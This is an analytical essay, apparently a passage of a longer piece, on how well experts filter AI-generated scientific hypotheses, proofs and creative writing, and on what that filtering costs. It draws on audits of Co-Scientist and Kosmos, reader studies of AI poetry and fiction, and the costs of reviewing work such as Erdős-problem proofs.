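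In a harder test, Gottweis and colleagues asked Co-Scientist to propose drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, inhibited several cell lines. The table shows the concentration of KIRA6 needed for half its maximum effect, so a lower number means more sensitive cells.

| Cell line | Concentration (nM) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
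| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
| TK6 (control, not leukaemia) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the control cells. But NOMO-1 was only slightly more sensitive than the control, and the other two leukaemia lines were much less sensitive, so KIRA6 is a promising lead for one subtype at most. Gottweis and colleagues also report that the other two drugs had little effect on MOLM-13, but KIRA6 was weakest on that line too, so the other drugs might have done better on KG-1a.

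Co-Scientist also suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Experts chose three, and drugs targeting two of them reduced fibrosis in small lab-grown models of human liver without poisoning the cells.

In the last test, researchers asked Co-Scientist to explain how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. Its top-ranked hypothesis matched the answer they had already discovered but not published. Nobody had to pick the right hypothesis from a longer list, so this success owes less to expert selection than the others do. But the researchers chose the question, and one correct answer doesn't show how often the system would be right about other unpublished discoveries.

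### Would the rejected drugs have worked too?

Three of the five drugs that the oncologists picked in the first leukaemia test worked, but this is weak evidence of their skill at choosing drugs. Someone picking five at random from their list of 30 would get at least three successes 30% of the time if 12 of the drugs on it worked, but only 4% of the time if six did. Nobody knows how many would have worked, because the researchers didn't report testing the other 25. The number could be fairly high, since many drugs will slow the growth of cultured cells at a high enough dose.

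Testing five randomly chosen drugs from the other 25 would have helped only a little. Three of the oncologists' five drugs worked. If one of the random five had also worked, a difference at least that large in the oncologists' favour would still arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 20% one takes more than 20 drugs in each group, and the oncologists saw only 30 in total.

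Co-Scientist's ranking also filtered the drugs. To measure its contribution, the researchers would also need to test drugs drawn at random from the original list of 2,300 and compare them with highly ranked ones. To measure the experts' contribution, they would compare highly ranked drugs with the oncologists' choices, using data from an audit of rejected drugs.

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) proposes describing such results in suitably modest terms: the system generated candidates that received laboratory support in a setting guided by experts. This is still an achievement. A team that wants a treatment can reasonably spend its money on the most promising drugs. A control group matters only when someone cites the success as evidence that the experts, or the AI system, choose well.

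### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos, a system from the company Edison Scientific, analyses a dataset and reads the literature for up to 12 hours, then writes reports on what it has found. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, had scientists check individual statements in these reports. The scientists repeated analyses or searched the literature themselves, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% of 102 statements accurate. The published percentages imply these counts:

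| Type of statement | Accurate | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |

Kosmos was least accurate at interpretation. Of its 19 interpretations, 8 were wrong, out of 21 errors across all categories. Because the sample is so small, the true accuracy for interpretations could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. A scientist deciding what to pursue needs the interpretation to be right, since a correct calculation can still support a wrong explanation.

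The overall accuracy of 79.4% also looks less reassuring for a whole discovery than for a single statement. Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims, so about five of them will be wrong. The audit didn't measure how many errors were harmless and how many undermined the conclusion.

Mitchener and colleagues chose the statements and the three reports, which they call representative without explaining how they picked them. The scientists could at first answer "unsure". The team then reviewed those answers and, where a statement was badly formed or incomplete, clarified it and asked for a definite verdict. This is a sensible way to check whether Kosmos's analysis was right, but ordinary readers would see the original, unclear statements.

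The paper also presents seven discoveries, over which people close to the project had more influence. Some of the scientists who supplied the datasets helped evaluate the discoveries and are co-authors of the paper. For one discovery, the team compared reports from two stages of a run and preferred the earlier one because its story was more cohesive. They rewrote its titles and summaries before Kosmos produced the final report. The paper doesn't report how many other discoveries the team considered, so we can't calculate a success rate from the seven.

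The most ambitious of the seven concerns why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, a brain area that Alzheimer's disease attacks early, are so vulnerable to ageing. Kosmos found that in these neurons, the genes for flippases, enzymes that keep certain fats on the inner side of the cell membrane, become less active with age. It proposed that the fats are then exposed on the outer side, where they mark the neurons for removal by the brain's immune cells.

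Mitchener and colleagues found the same pattern in another group's mouse data and a similar one in tissue from people with Alzheimer's disease. They did part of this checking with Edison's own data-analysis agent, whose results supported the claim in all five runs on each mouse dataset and in four of five on the human data. Repeated runs of one company's agent on the same data are not independent tests, so the second mouse dataset and the human tissue are stronger evidence. They support the data-analysis finding that gene activity changes, but they don't show that immune cells actually remove the neurons, which is the interpretation that would make the finding important.

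### Outside laboratories and hypotheses that should fail

An outside laboratory can reduce the influence of people who want a system to succeed. In *Hakken* (2026), an AI system predicted missing links in a large network of biomedical knowledge, and further filtering left almost 3,000 prioritised hypotheses. Biomedical experts chose three for an independent contract laboratory to test. But the three were the ones with a confidence score above 0.8, so whatever the laboratory finds, the experiment can't separate the experts' judgement from the score. It also leaves the value of the other hypotheses unknown.

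*VERITAS* (2026), which describes an AI system that tests hypotheses using medical images, deals with selective testing in a different way. Its 64 test hypotheses include many that a good system should not support:

| Kind of hypothesis | Number |
|---|---|
| Established clinical findings, which the system should support | 37 |
| Findings with the direction reversed, which it should refute | 12 |
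| Nonsense with no biological basis | 4 |
| Plausible claims about groups too small to test properly | 6 |
| Claims that need data the system doesn't have | 5 |

A system that supported every hypothesis would be right about 37 of the 64, or 58%, but its errors on the other 27 would show that it couldn't tell good hypotheses from bad ones. A study that tests only promising candidates lacks this check. However, the 64-hypothesis test requires answers that are known in advance. A model may already have read about the established findings, so a good score doesn't show that it can judge a new idea.

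The same method would work on experts. A laboratory could hide a few hypotheses it already knows to be false among the ones its experts review, and count how many they accept. It could then estimate the experts' false positive rate without new experiments.

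## How well do people judge machine-made creative work?

The standard for creative work is the judgement of some group of people, so the difficulty is deciding whose judgement should count. No experiment can show that a panel of editors chose the wrong poem, as one could show that a panel of oncologists chose the wrong drug. Poets, students and book buyers often disagree, and ordinary readers have sometimes preferred AI writing that trained writers disliked.

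### Experts without a definition

The psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced the *consensual assessment technique*, now a standard method in creativity research, in 1982. Instead of trying to write down what makes something creative, she counted a poem or collage as creative to the extent that suitable observers independently agree that it is. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011) set out the procedure in *Consensual Assessment*:

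1. A group of people do the same open-ended task, such as making a collage or completing a short poem.
2. The researcher recruits judges who know that kind of work and have roughly equal experience of it.
3. Each judge rates the pieces alone, in a different random order, without training or a definition of creativity. Judges compare the pieces with one another, not with the masterpieces of the field.
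4. If the task is new, the judges also rate technical skill and aesthetic appeal, so the researcher can check that "creative" doesn't just mean "well made" or "likeable".
5. The researcher measures agreement afterwards and averages the ratings if it reaches about 0.70.

Expert panels usually agree in their ratings. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) put typical agreement above 0.70 and often as high as the 0.90s.

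These figures overstate how well individual judges agree, because they describe the average of a whole panel, often of ten people. By the Spearman–Brown formula, ten judges reach a reliability of 0.70 when any two of them correlate at only 0.19. The reviewers in the 2024 ideation study, whose novelty scores were too noisy for choosing individual ideas, would also reach 0.70 if ten of them read each idea. Cseh and Jeffries (2019), in their critical review *A scattered CAT*, warn that researchers may inflate consensus just by adding judges.

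Hennessey and colleagues treat agreement as validity by definition, so a piece is highly creative if suitable judges independently agree that it is. Data from Kaufman and colleagues show a problem with this definition, which is that agreement also depends on the number of judges. They asked ten published poets and 106 students to rate 205 three-line science-fiction poems, which other students had written in ten minutes. Agreement was 0.83 for the poets and 0.94 for the students, but ten students would have reached only about 0.58. These figures imply a reliability of about 0.33 for one poet's ratings and about 0.12 for one student's.

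The two panels ranked the poems in nearly unrelated orders, even though both pass the 0.70 test. Their average ratings correlated at only 0.22, and correcting for noise raises this only to about 0.24. Amabile's requirement that judges know the field would exclude the students, but then the researcher largely settles what counts as creative by choosing the judges, before anyone measures agreement.

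The students also seem to have given higher ratings, averaging 4.47 against the poets' 3.09. This comparison may contain an error, because the paper lists a highest average student rating of 6.88 on a scale that ended at 6.

Expertise seems to matter less for some kinds of work. Cseh and Jeffries describe one study in which film critics' and novices' ratings correlated very highly, and another in which gifted young writers judged poems and stories much as experts did. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, suggest using such "quasi-experts" as a compromise. Novices can also be trained to imitate experts. Hennessey and colleagues report that after novices studied 16 drawings alongside experts' ratings, their ratings of new drawings correlated with the experts' at 0.91. This training is useful if experts are scarce, but it teaches novices the experts' standard without testing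 whether that standard is sound.

### Judging by checklist

In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) gave the judges explicit criteria instead. Eight creative-writing experts helped them devise 14 yes-or-no tests based on the Torrance test, an older measure of creative thinking. One test is whether the writer makes the fictional world believable to the senses. Ten other experts, including lecturers, literary agents and writers, then applied the tests to 48 stories, with three experts judging each story. Twelve of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and three language models each wrote their own versions of those twelve from one-sentence plot summaries.

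The magazine's stories passed 84.7% of the tests, and the models' stories passed between 9% and 30%. Those models are long out of date, but the figures for agreement are still useful. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged 0.41 across the 14 tests. It was highest, at 0.66, for rhetorical complexity and originality of theme, and only 0.27 for whether the story was coherent and understandable, which sounds like one of the easier things to check.

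The experts agreed better on how many tests a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69. This is about twice the 0.33 for a single poet rating the students' poems, but the stories also differed far more in quality. The judges' scores could still have correlated strongly if they had recognised the magazine's stories and scored all the others at random. So the result doesn't show that experts with a checklist can rank stories of similar quality, as an editor choosing among competent AI stories would need to do.

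### Lay readers and AI poems

*People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry* (Hedrih, 2025) describes two experiments in which Brian Porter and Edouard Machery tested ordinary readers in 2024, using poems by ChatGPT-3.5. In one, 1,634 Americans each saw five poems by a famous poet, such as Whitman or Plath, and five imitations, and guessed which were which. Their guesses were slightly worse than chance, and the five poems they least often took for human work were all by human poets. In the other, 696 people rated poems on qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality, and gave the AI poems higher ratings.

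Porter and Machery called the AI poems "indistinguishable" from human ones. Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, disputes this in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. He attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule is right for about 88% of the AI poems and 88% of the human ones. He wrote the rule after reading these poems, which inflates its accuracy on them, but it was also right for 85% of the 702 poems in a published anthology.

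So the poems were fairly easy to tell apart for someone who knew what to look for. Most of the readers didn't, as about 90% read poetry a few times a year or less. They complained more often that a poem didn't make sense when a human had written it, and Porter and Machery think they mistook difficulty for machine-made incoherence. Readers with more experience did no measurably better, but the sample had so few regular poetry readers that this is weak evidence about how poets would do.

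Davis found that some of the imitations copied the poets' own work. One "Chaucer" poem consisted of lines from the *Canterbury Tales*, and one "Dickinson" poem opened with a whole stanza of hers, so readers who admired that stanza were admiring Dickinson's writing.

Readers may have had good reason to prefer the AI poems, even if those poems were worse. Davis thinks it close to an objective truth that a real Whitman poem is better than the imitation, but he allows that someone may reasonably prefer a cheerful, shallow poem. Porter and Machery similarly suggest that simple poems convey a mood or theme more clearly to people who don't want to study them. Critics and other readers also disagreed about poetry long before AI. Davis recalls that when the critic I. A. Richards gave students unsigned poems in the 1920s, some sneered at John Donne and Gerard Manley Hopkins and praised much weaker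 verse.

A *New York Times* quiz in March 2026 repeated the comparison with prose and newer models. Of the more than 86,000 readers who took part, 54% preferred the AI passages. Chance can't explain a majority among so many readers, but the quiz had only five pairs of passages, so it is weak evidence about AI writing in general. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post by a quiz-taker, points out that Claude had chosen the human passages and that not all of them were especially good. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) adds that short extracts don't test whether a writer can stay coherent over a longer piece.

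### How fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared how trained and general readers judged the same texts. They recruited 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and had them imitate 50 famous authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three AI models worked from the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts from each author. The 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts in pairs, without knowing which was which.

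For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the author's complete books, excluding the passages that the writers had been asked to imitate.

They report readers' preferences as odds ratios, which can easily look stronger than the preferences were. If readers choose the AI excerpt with probability $p$, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the human excerpt's odds are the inverse. Dividing one by the other gives

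$$\text{OR} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

An odds ratio of 8.16, for example, means that readers chose the AI excerpt 74% of the time, or about 2.9 times as often as the human one. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI. The shares for fine-tuned models are published figures, and the others were calculated with the formula.

| Question | Trained writers: prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI | General readers: prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
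|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | 27% | 58% | 57% | 70% |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% | 51% | 80% |

The trained writers clearly rejected the prompted AI's work but narrowly preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing (58%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 63%). Their rejection of the prompted work seems to have been partly a reaction to a recognisable machine style. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, the writers most disliked those the detector scored as most machine-like, partly because of clichés.

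The trained writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did. On the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts, kappa was 0.67 among the trained writers and 0.12 among the general readers. The general readers preferred the AI more strongly on average, but one reader's choice did little to predict another's. The trained writers mostly agreed on which AI excerpts were better than the human-written ones they were compared with, which makes them much better suited to filtering individual pieces, at least for someone who shares their taste.

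The fine-tuned AI had an advantage, because it had learned from each author's complete books while the human writers had 20 excerpts. The writers were also imitating someone else, so the study didn't test how their own fiction would have fared. Each fine-tuned model supplied only one excerpt, so the reversal is based on 30 AI excerpts, none longer than about a page and a half.

### The effect of an AI label

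Readers rate a piece lower if they think a machine wrote it, even when the words are the same. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants that changed only what people believed about each writing sample's author. According to the University of Michigan's business school, disclosing AI use lowered evaluations by 6.2% on average. Readers saw the work as less authentic, which statistically accounted for at least part of the drop.

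The researchers tried to remove the penalty for AI authorship by describing the program as highly capable or giving it a name and a gender, but nothing reliably helped, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. eWeek reports that Porter and Machery found a similar effect with poems, which people rated lower when told that AI had written them.

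*Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an earlier paper by Raj and colleagues, is the one contrary result. It reported that disclosure had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories, but the team withdrew it in June 2024. The later series deserves far more weight because of its size, and a smaller study could miss a 6% penalty. The penalty may also shrink as readers get used to AI writing.

If every candidate is labeled as AI-made and readers mark them all down equally for it, the ranking stays the same. The label can change which pieces are selected when AI and human work compete, or when a piece has to reach a fixed score. Hiding the source from reviewers prevents both problems.

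Labels can also change the work itself. In the experiments in *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, most people who expected their use of an AI image generator to be disclosed left the image-making to the machine, apparently because they feared that nobody would recognise their contribution. Audiences noticed the difference in the pictures regardless of the label. Judges may also lose some interest. Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work* reports that, in an experiment with slogans, raters who thought AI had written the slogans found the task less meaningful, though only by about 0.07 standard deviations.

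### Sameness across a collection

Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had access to AI-generated ideas, but these stories were also more similar to each other.

Readers who rate pieces one at a time can't detect this loss, because sameness shows only when pieces are compared. Suppose ten stories about a lighthouse keeper each get an average rating of 8, and ten stories on ten other subjects each get 7. A magazine that prints the ten highest-rated stories will print only lighthouse stories, even though every rating was fair. Comparing pieces in pairs doesn't help if each pair contains one human and one AI piece, since nobody compares the AI pieces with one another. An editor can avoid the problem by judging each story by what it adds to those already accepted, since a second lighthouse story adds less than the first.

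Davis's examination of the ChatGPT poems shows how much sameness readers can miss. He set aside the copied Chaucer and looked at the other 49 poems, which were supposed to imitate ten very different poets:

| Feature | AI poems, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Regular alternation of stressed and unstressed syllables | 47 |
| Built entirely from four-line stanzas | 42 |
| Shakespearean sonnets | 5 |
| Single couplets | 2 |

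All five imitations of T. S. Eliot contain the word "city" or "cityscape". A reader could rate any one of these poems highly, but a publisher would struggle to sell a book of them because of the repetition.

Those poems came from one old model with nearly identical prompts, so they are poor evidence about current systems. The fine-tuning experiment doesn't help, because a model that wrote only one excerpt could not repeat itself. The evidence from science is mixed. The agent in the 2024 ideation study mostly repeated itself, but the output of the reasoning models in the Chicago survey was about as varied as the scientists'. Neither result shows how varied a current model's fiction would be.

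### Predicting what audiences will like

Publishers and producers often care more about whether people will like a work than about whether it is good, and they can misjudge what people will like. The fine-tuning study suggests that trained writers could mislead them. The writers chose the prompted AI's excerpts as better written only 27% of the time, while general readers chose them 57% of the time. A publisher who used the writers' choices to predict the public's preference would have been wrong. However, nobody in the study had to buy anything, and people who like a one-page excerpt may not buy the novel.

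Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, tested how well circus professionals and laypeople could predict new acts' success with audiences. The participants were 177 performers who create acts, 120 managers who choose them, 42 people who did both jobs, and 150 laypeople. The Association for Psychological Science's *Who's the Better Judge of a Good Idea* describes the method. Each participant watched ten videos from a pool of 100 and predicted how many people would like each act, share it and pay to see it. Berg then showed one video each to 13,248 members of the public, so about 130 people saw each act. These viewers rated the act and could also share it online and give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

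The creators predicted these reactions more accurately than the managers, who did no better than the laypeople. People with both roles came in between. The creators were better at recognising which unusual acts would succeed, but they lost this advantage when judging their own acts, whose appeal they overestimated. Choosing acts was the managers' job, so their result suggests that experience of selection does not necessarily make someone good at it.

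Most of the managers had once been creators, according to Lee (2016). Their new job may have dulled their judgement, or people who become managers may have had more conventional tastes all along. To separate these explanations, Berg randomly assigned people in a laboratory experiment either to invent product ideas or to list criteria for judging them. Everyone then ranked the same four products, for which he already knew consumers' preferences. Those who had invented ideas were more likely to put the best product first.

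This is good evidence that even briefly generating ideas changes how people judge them. But the most popular product was also highly novel, so anything that made people favour novelty would have improved their answers. If it had been conventional, the same exercise might have made them less accurate.

Berg's results suggest asking working writers, and not only editors, to choose among AI-written stories. Creators in the circus study were weak at judging their own work, but these writers would be judging stories they didn't write. However, Berg tested only human acts, and the trained writers disliked the prompted AI's prose, which shows that creators can also misjudge what the public will like.

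## What does expert filtering cost?

Si and colleagues published what they paid people in both of their studies, so the cost of expert filtering can be estimated. In the 2024 ideation study, they paid $25 per review, and reviewers took 32 minutes on average. At that rate, reviewing each of the AI agent's roughly 200 distinct ideas on a topic three times would cost $15,000 and take about 320 hours. Reviewing all 4,000 ideas three times, including duplicates, would cost $300,000, so removing the duplicates by machine cuts the reviewing cost by 95%.

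Carrying out an idea costs far more than reviewing it. In the execution study, Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour for an average of 103 hours, plus a $600 bonus for finishing. That comes to about $2,660 before computing costs, roughly 35 times the price of three reviews of an idea. Each review of a finished project cost another $50.

| Step | Time per idea | Cost per idea | Cost for 200 ideas |
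|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviews of the proposal | 1.6 hours | $75 | $15,000 |
| Thirteen reviews of the proposal | 6.9 hours | $325 | $65,000 |
| Carrying out the idea | 103 hours | $2,660 | $532,000 |
| Four reviews of the finished project | 3.5 hours | $200 | $40,000 |

The table includes thirteen reviews because an idea needs roughly that many for a reliable novelty score.

These rates are well below what senior specialists charge. Reviewers earned about $47 an hour, and most were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. If reviewers charged $200 an hour, three reviews of each of the 200 ideas would cost about $64,000. The people who carried out the ideas could also publish the projects as their own, which made the low pay more acceptable.

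### Is the reading worth its price?

Suppose a laboratory plans to carry out 20 of the 200 ideas. The $15,000 for reviews would pay for between five and six more projects, so the laboratory could instead skip the reviews and carry out about 26 ideas chosen at random. If 5% of the ideas are good, the random choice will include 1.3 good ones on average.

The ratings for the AI ideas' effectiveness correlated with the results at 0.17. If that is the true correlation, and ratings and outcomes follow bell curves, the 20 top-rated ideas will include about 1.7 good ones. Testing is so expensive here that the filter pays for itself at any correlation above about 0.07. But the execution study was too small to rule out a correlation of zero. In that case, the top 20 would include just one good idea, the same as 20 chosen at random, and the laboratory would have wasted the money it spent on ratings.

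Thirteen reviews of each idea would cost as much as 24 more projects. The ratings would justify that cost only if they more than doubled the share of good ideas among those chosen. If a test cost only $75, the money for three reviews of each idea would pay to test them all without filtering them first.

### When a program does the checking

Some mathematics comes close to that situation. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 conjectures from the Erdős problem database that were still open in August 2026. Each model had one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and a program checked every solution. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures and the other models resolved none. At that rate, one resolution by GPT-6 Astra costs about $10,000.

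The actual cost was higher. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered its spending at an older model's rates, and the attempts that ran out of budget actually cost $545–572 each. They corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices, which excluded a third conjecture that Astra had disproved for $405. These figures imply that the run cost about $37,000, or roughly $12,000 for each of the three conjectures, including the excluded one. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought the total to five conjectures and more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each.

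Nearly all of this cost is for computing. Nobody had to read the failures, whereas the mathematicians who checked Gemini's answers to Erdős problems read about 15 for each one worth having. With formal verification, a program checks correctness, but the computing budget has to cover writing a proof that the program can check. The money may run out while the model is formalising a correct argument.

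People still had to prepare the test. Bloom, who runs the database, selected the problems from 652 open ones and reviewed the 18 formal statements that an AI pipeline had written. The other 50 statements came from a public library. This work only has to be done once, because the same statements can test every later model.

Human referees have to grade each new system's answers from scratch. First Proof (2026) brought thirty reviewers together for two days to grade its third batch. They had at most 45 solutions to read, so each solution took about 1.3 working days of expert time. GPT-6 Astra's ten answers cost $36 to generate, or $3.60 each. Even at the $47 an hour that reviewers earned in the ideation study, reviewing would cost about $500 per solution, or 140 times as much as generating one with GPT-6 Astra. ProofCouncil was much more expensive to run, at $1,888 for the batch, but reviewing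 its answers would still cost more than generating them.

Experts also still have to understand a proof after it has been formally verified. One conjecture that Astra disproved dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Bloom reinterpreted the disproof in terms of lattices while trying to understand it. Adamczewski and Bloom describe Bloom's explanations of the five solutions as placeholders until experts write full papers.

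### Is checking now the constraint?

Scientists report that AI has given them more hypotheses than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed 15 million interactions with Gemini. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they spent most of that time on research.

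Hall's article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports a survey of 637 scientists. Of these, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research in the past two years. Among those who saved time with AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. For someone in that group who saves seven hours a week, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

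The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users, and they estimated their own savings. The survey also didn't examine whether the untested hypotheses were good. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that many of them seem worth considering. But a backlog full of poor ideas would be a reason to filter more strictly rather than build more laboratories.

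A growing backlog may reflect a shortage of experimental capacity or data rather than of expert judgement. Nearly a quarter of the scientists said physical experiments or data collection held them back, and the share was closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. In those fields, as Gamble points out, checking the model's output often means running the experiment. Faster reviewing would help there only if it led laboratories to choose better experiments.

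Usage records give a less direct measure of checking. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists followed up on the AI's output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. This figure doesn't show how much of their work they verified, because follow-ups also included requests for clarification and revision, and the records omit any checking scientists did outside the conversation.

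Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist at Google DeepMind, says in the company's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output. Finding that claim may take a scientist with deep expertise, so cheaper staff can't always do the reading.

### Screening by machine first

The obvious way to reduce the cost of expert filtering is to have a program discard most candidates before anyone reads them. In the earlier pool of 1,000 candidates, 20 are good. If a program keeps 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, experts will read 312 candidates instead of 1,000. An expert who judges 80% of both kinds correctly will then pass about 14 good candidates and 59 bad ones, compared with 16 good and 196 bad without the program.

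In this example, the laboratory loses about two good candidates but avoids more than two-thirds of the reading and many failed tests. That trade is usually worthwhile. However, these figures are based on the assumption that the program and the expert make independent errors. Nobody will notice the lost candidates unless the laboratory tests a sample of those the program rejected.

Google's *Gemini for Science* describes pilots of AI reviewing tools with ICML, STOC and NeurIPS, three large computer science conferences. Before a conference lets such a tool turn papers away, it should find out how many sound papers the tool would reject, preferably from someone other than the company that makes it.

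### Limits on submissions

First Proof opened its first batch to everyone. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet. In later batches they limited submissions and ran a handful of systems themselves. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) gave each system one attempt per question.

A limit like this keeps the reading manageable but can exclude good work. Astra proved two of the Erdős conjectures in only one of three attempts, so a contest that allowed a single attempt would probably have missed both.

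Limiting submissions is less harmful than limiting attempts. Someone with access to Lean, which checks proofs automatically, can try a problem a hundred times in private and submit only the proof that passes, which adds no work for the reader. Without an automatic check, a limit on submissions forces the sender to guess which of a hundred ideas to submit, and the sender may be worse at this filtering than the experts.

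### Penalties for wrong answers

Negative scores, such as those in First Proof's third batch, change which answers are worth submitting. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, a correct answer earns $R$ and a wrong one loses $L$, then submitting it gains $pR - (1-p)L$ on average. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{L}{R+L}$$

First Proof gives a fully correct solution a score of 1, and its lowest score is −1. If those are the only two possible outcomes, a system should submit only if it is at least 50% confident that its solution is correct.

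Penalizing a wrong answer as much as a correct one is rewarded is sensible for testing whether a system knows when it is wrong, but it would be too strict for most research. If an expert can check an answer for $500 and a correct one is worth $10,000, the answer is worth checking whenever its chance of being correct exceeds 5%. To match that threshold, the penalty for a wrong answer should be one-nineteenth of the reward for a correct one. With equal rewards and penalties, the system would withhold every answer with a chance between 5% and 50%, including many that the expert would have wanted.

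A penalty also works only if the generator can judge its own output. Siege, Anthropic's system, left half the questions unanswered, but every submission from Humanize, the open-weight system, contained major errors despite the risk of a negative score. Neither system was tested on the same problems without the penalty, so the rule's effect on either is unknown.

Penalising untested hypotheses for being wrong would mostly discourage surprising ideas, which usually fail even when they are worth testing. It would be fairer to penalise faults that a careful sender could have found, such as a false citation or a dataset that doesn't exist. First Proof partly does this by scoring exposition and attribution separately. These scores encourage more readable proofs, although a third of ProofCouncil's answers still had negative average scores for exposition.

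### Human checkpoints

Experts can also save time by reviewing the work only at a few chosen stages. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out complete social science studies using four datasets, including modern health surveys and Qing-dynasty Chinese population registers. In half of the 200 main runs, the agents worked without interruption and wrote their own statistical code. In the other half, fixed code handled the data and a person had to approve the research question, the method for separating cause from correlation, and the final paper. Three experts, who didn't know which runs were which, found critical failures in 72% of the uninterrupted runs and 16% of the others.

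This difference combines the checkpoints with the fixed code. Zhu and colleagues separated the two in a smaller experiment with 20 runs for each combination, and these were the failure rates:

| | With checkpoints | Without checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code | 45% | 70% |

Averaged over the rows, checkpoints reduced failures from 52.5% to 32.5%, but with 40 runs on each side, that difference could be due to chance. Fixed code reduced failures from 57.5% to 27.5%, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The evidence is therefore stronger for fixed code, which needs no expert time once someone has written it, than for checkpoints.

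The 16% also depends on how Zhu and colleagues counted failures. If a person found a serious flaw and refused to approve the paper, the run counted as a success because the system had contained the error. By that measure, a person who rejected every paper would have a failure rate of zero. Of the 100 runs with checkpoints, 35 lacked a credible method for establishing cause, but only 16 counted as failures. For a laboratory that wants usable papers, the relevant figure is the 65 runs that had a credible method, compared with 31 of the uninterrupted runs. Checkpoints therefore roughly doubled the yield, which is a large improvement but not a fourfold one.

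Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent at the checkpoints, so their experiment can't show whether the improvement was worth the labour. If each decision took half an hour, 100 runs would need up to 150 hours.

The placement of checkpoints also affects how much work is wasted. In one run, the AI proposed to study how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing rural people who joined it with people in cities. The question passed the first checkpoint. A statistical test then showed that the two groups had already been on different trends before the scheme began, which ruined the comparison. The AI reviewers played the problem down at first, and the study went through several drafts before a person stopped it at the last checkpoint. Stopping it right after the test would have avoided that drafting.

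An early checkpoint also prevents people from choosing a method because they like its results. In this design, they had to approve the method before seeing the final estimates. But an expert who checks only the beginning will miss later errors, including conclusions that don't match the statistics, so a late checkpoint is still necessary. It will take less expert time if earlier checkpoints have removed the hopeless projects.

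### Who pays the reader?

A laboratory that generates its own hypotheses also pays experts to review them, so it has a reason to stop generating more when those experts fall behind. People who send AI output to someone else's experts don't have this reason to stop, because they don't pay for the review.

The effort of writing used to limit how much people could submit for review. Human writers in the ideation study spent 5.5 hours per idea and earned about $400 each, including bonuses. Three reviews took 1.6 hours and cost $75, so writing an idea took more than three times as long as reviewing it. Reviewing can now take more effort than writing, since GPT-6 Astra produces proofs for $3.60 that take more than a day of expert time to referee.

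Volunteers already supply much of the time that expert filtering takes. NeurIPS received more than 21,000 papers in 2025. If each paper has four reviewers, and each spends 52.5 minutes, the average in the execution study, one round of reviews takes about 73,000 hours. At that study's rate of $50 per review, the reviews would cost more than $4 million. Conference reviewers are generally unpaid, and the papers they review are longer than the four-page ones in the study.

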